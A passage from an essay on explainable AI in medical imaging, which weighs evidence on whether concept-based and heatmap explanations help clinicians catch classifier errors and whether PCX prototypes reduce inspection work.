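The dermatologists could also have improved without getting better at spotting the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was 86.5% accurate on the test set that the images came from, which was higher than the dermatologists' average in either phase, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their accuracy. They did agree with it slightly more often with explanations. In the 753 cases of the eye-tracking analysis, they disagreed with the classifier 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. Separating the two effects would require comparing the phases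 on only the images that the classifier got wrong. The eye-tracking analysis found no significant difference between the phases on such images, but it measured where people looked, not whether they overruled the classifier.

The classifier learned the characteristics during training, from images that dermatologists had annotated, so it wasn't a post-hoc case either. A post-hoc method has to find such concepts in a network that wasn't trained to recognize them, so its explanations could well be less accurate and less helpful.

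### When the AI is wrong

Most research with doctors has concerned other kinds of explanation, mainly heatmaps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, six of them concept-based. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the review rates 31 as having a high risk of bias. The studies that measured each outcome explicitly had these results:

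| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding blind acceptance of AI errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the closest to error detection, and it has the fewest studies and the worst results. Both studies with positive results used designs meant specifically to discourage blind acceptance. In one study with negative results, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

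Ud Din and colleagues conclude that concept-based methods are associated with better results on several measures, including blind acceptance. But none of the studies they list under TCAV, concept bottleneck models or PCX is among the 11 that addressed blind acceptance. The concept-based studies do support the claim that clinicians like concepts. For example, 46 clinicians tested a concept-based system for ultrasound in pregnancy and found its outlines useful in 72.4% of cases.

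Explanations can also make no difference. When 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps during their normal work, they didn't change their diagnoses. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians about explanations given as text, images or both (*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 2026). Eighty-eight percent agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The explanations didn't prevent this mistake, though the figure alone doesn't show whether they increased trust.

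*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps made experts more likely to follow correct predictions and more likely to overrule wrong ones. Concept explanations might have the same effect, but an explanation that wrongly reports a concept could also mislead people. For example, a doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one even when the border is regular.

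### Does PCX save people work?

Dreyer and colleagues present PCX as a way to reduce human assessment, since people can inspect a few prototypes per class instead of many single explanations. They found the watermark on the cartons and the mislabelled tigers with it, which shows that someone who knows the method well can use it to find errors. But in their experiments they took measurements only on networks, not on people, so their results don't show how long other people would need or how many errors they would miss.

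The amount of work saved also depends on the number of classes. With eight prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, someone would have to inspect 8,000 prototypes and make sense of several concepts in each. There are far fewer prototypes than the million or so training images, but inspecting them would still be a lot of work.

Ud Din and colleagues list a study in which five gastroenterologists compared explanations from PCX, Concept Relevance Propagation, TCAV and Grad-CAM, and preferred the concept-based ones for clinical relevance. Five people's preferences are little evidence that PCX saves effort or helps detect errors, and no published study seems to have measured whether it does either. Researchers could test this directly by planting faults such as the watermark in some classifiers and leaving others sound. They would give one group of participants prototypes and another the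 same number of ordinary heatmaps, then compare how many faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took.
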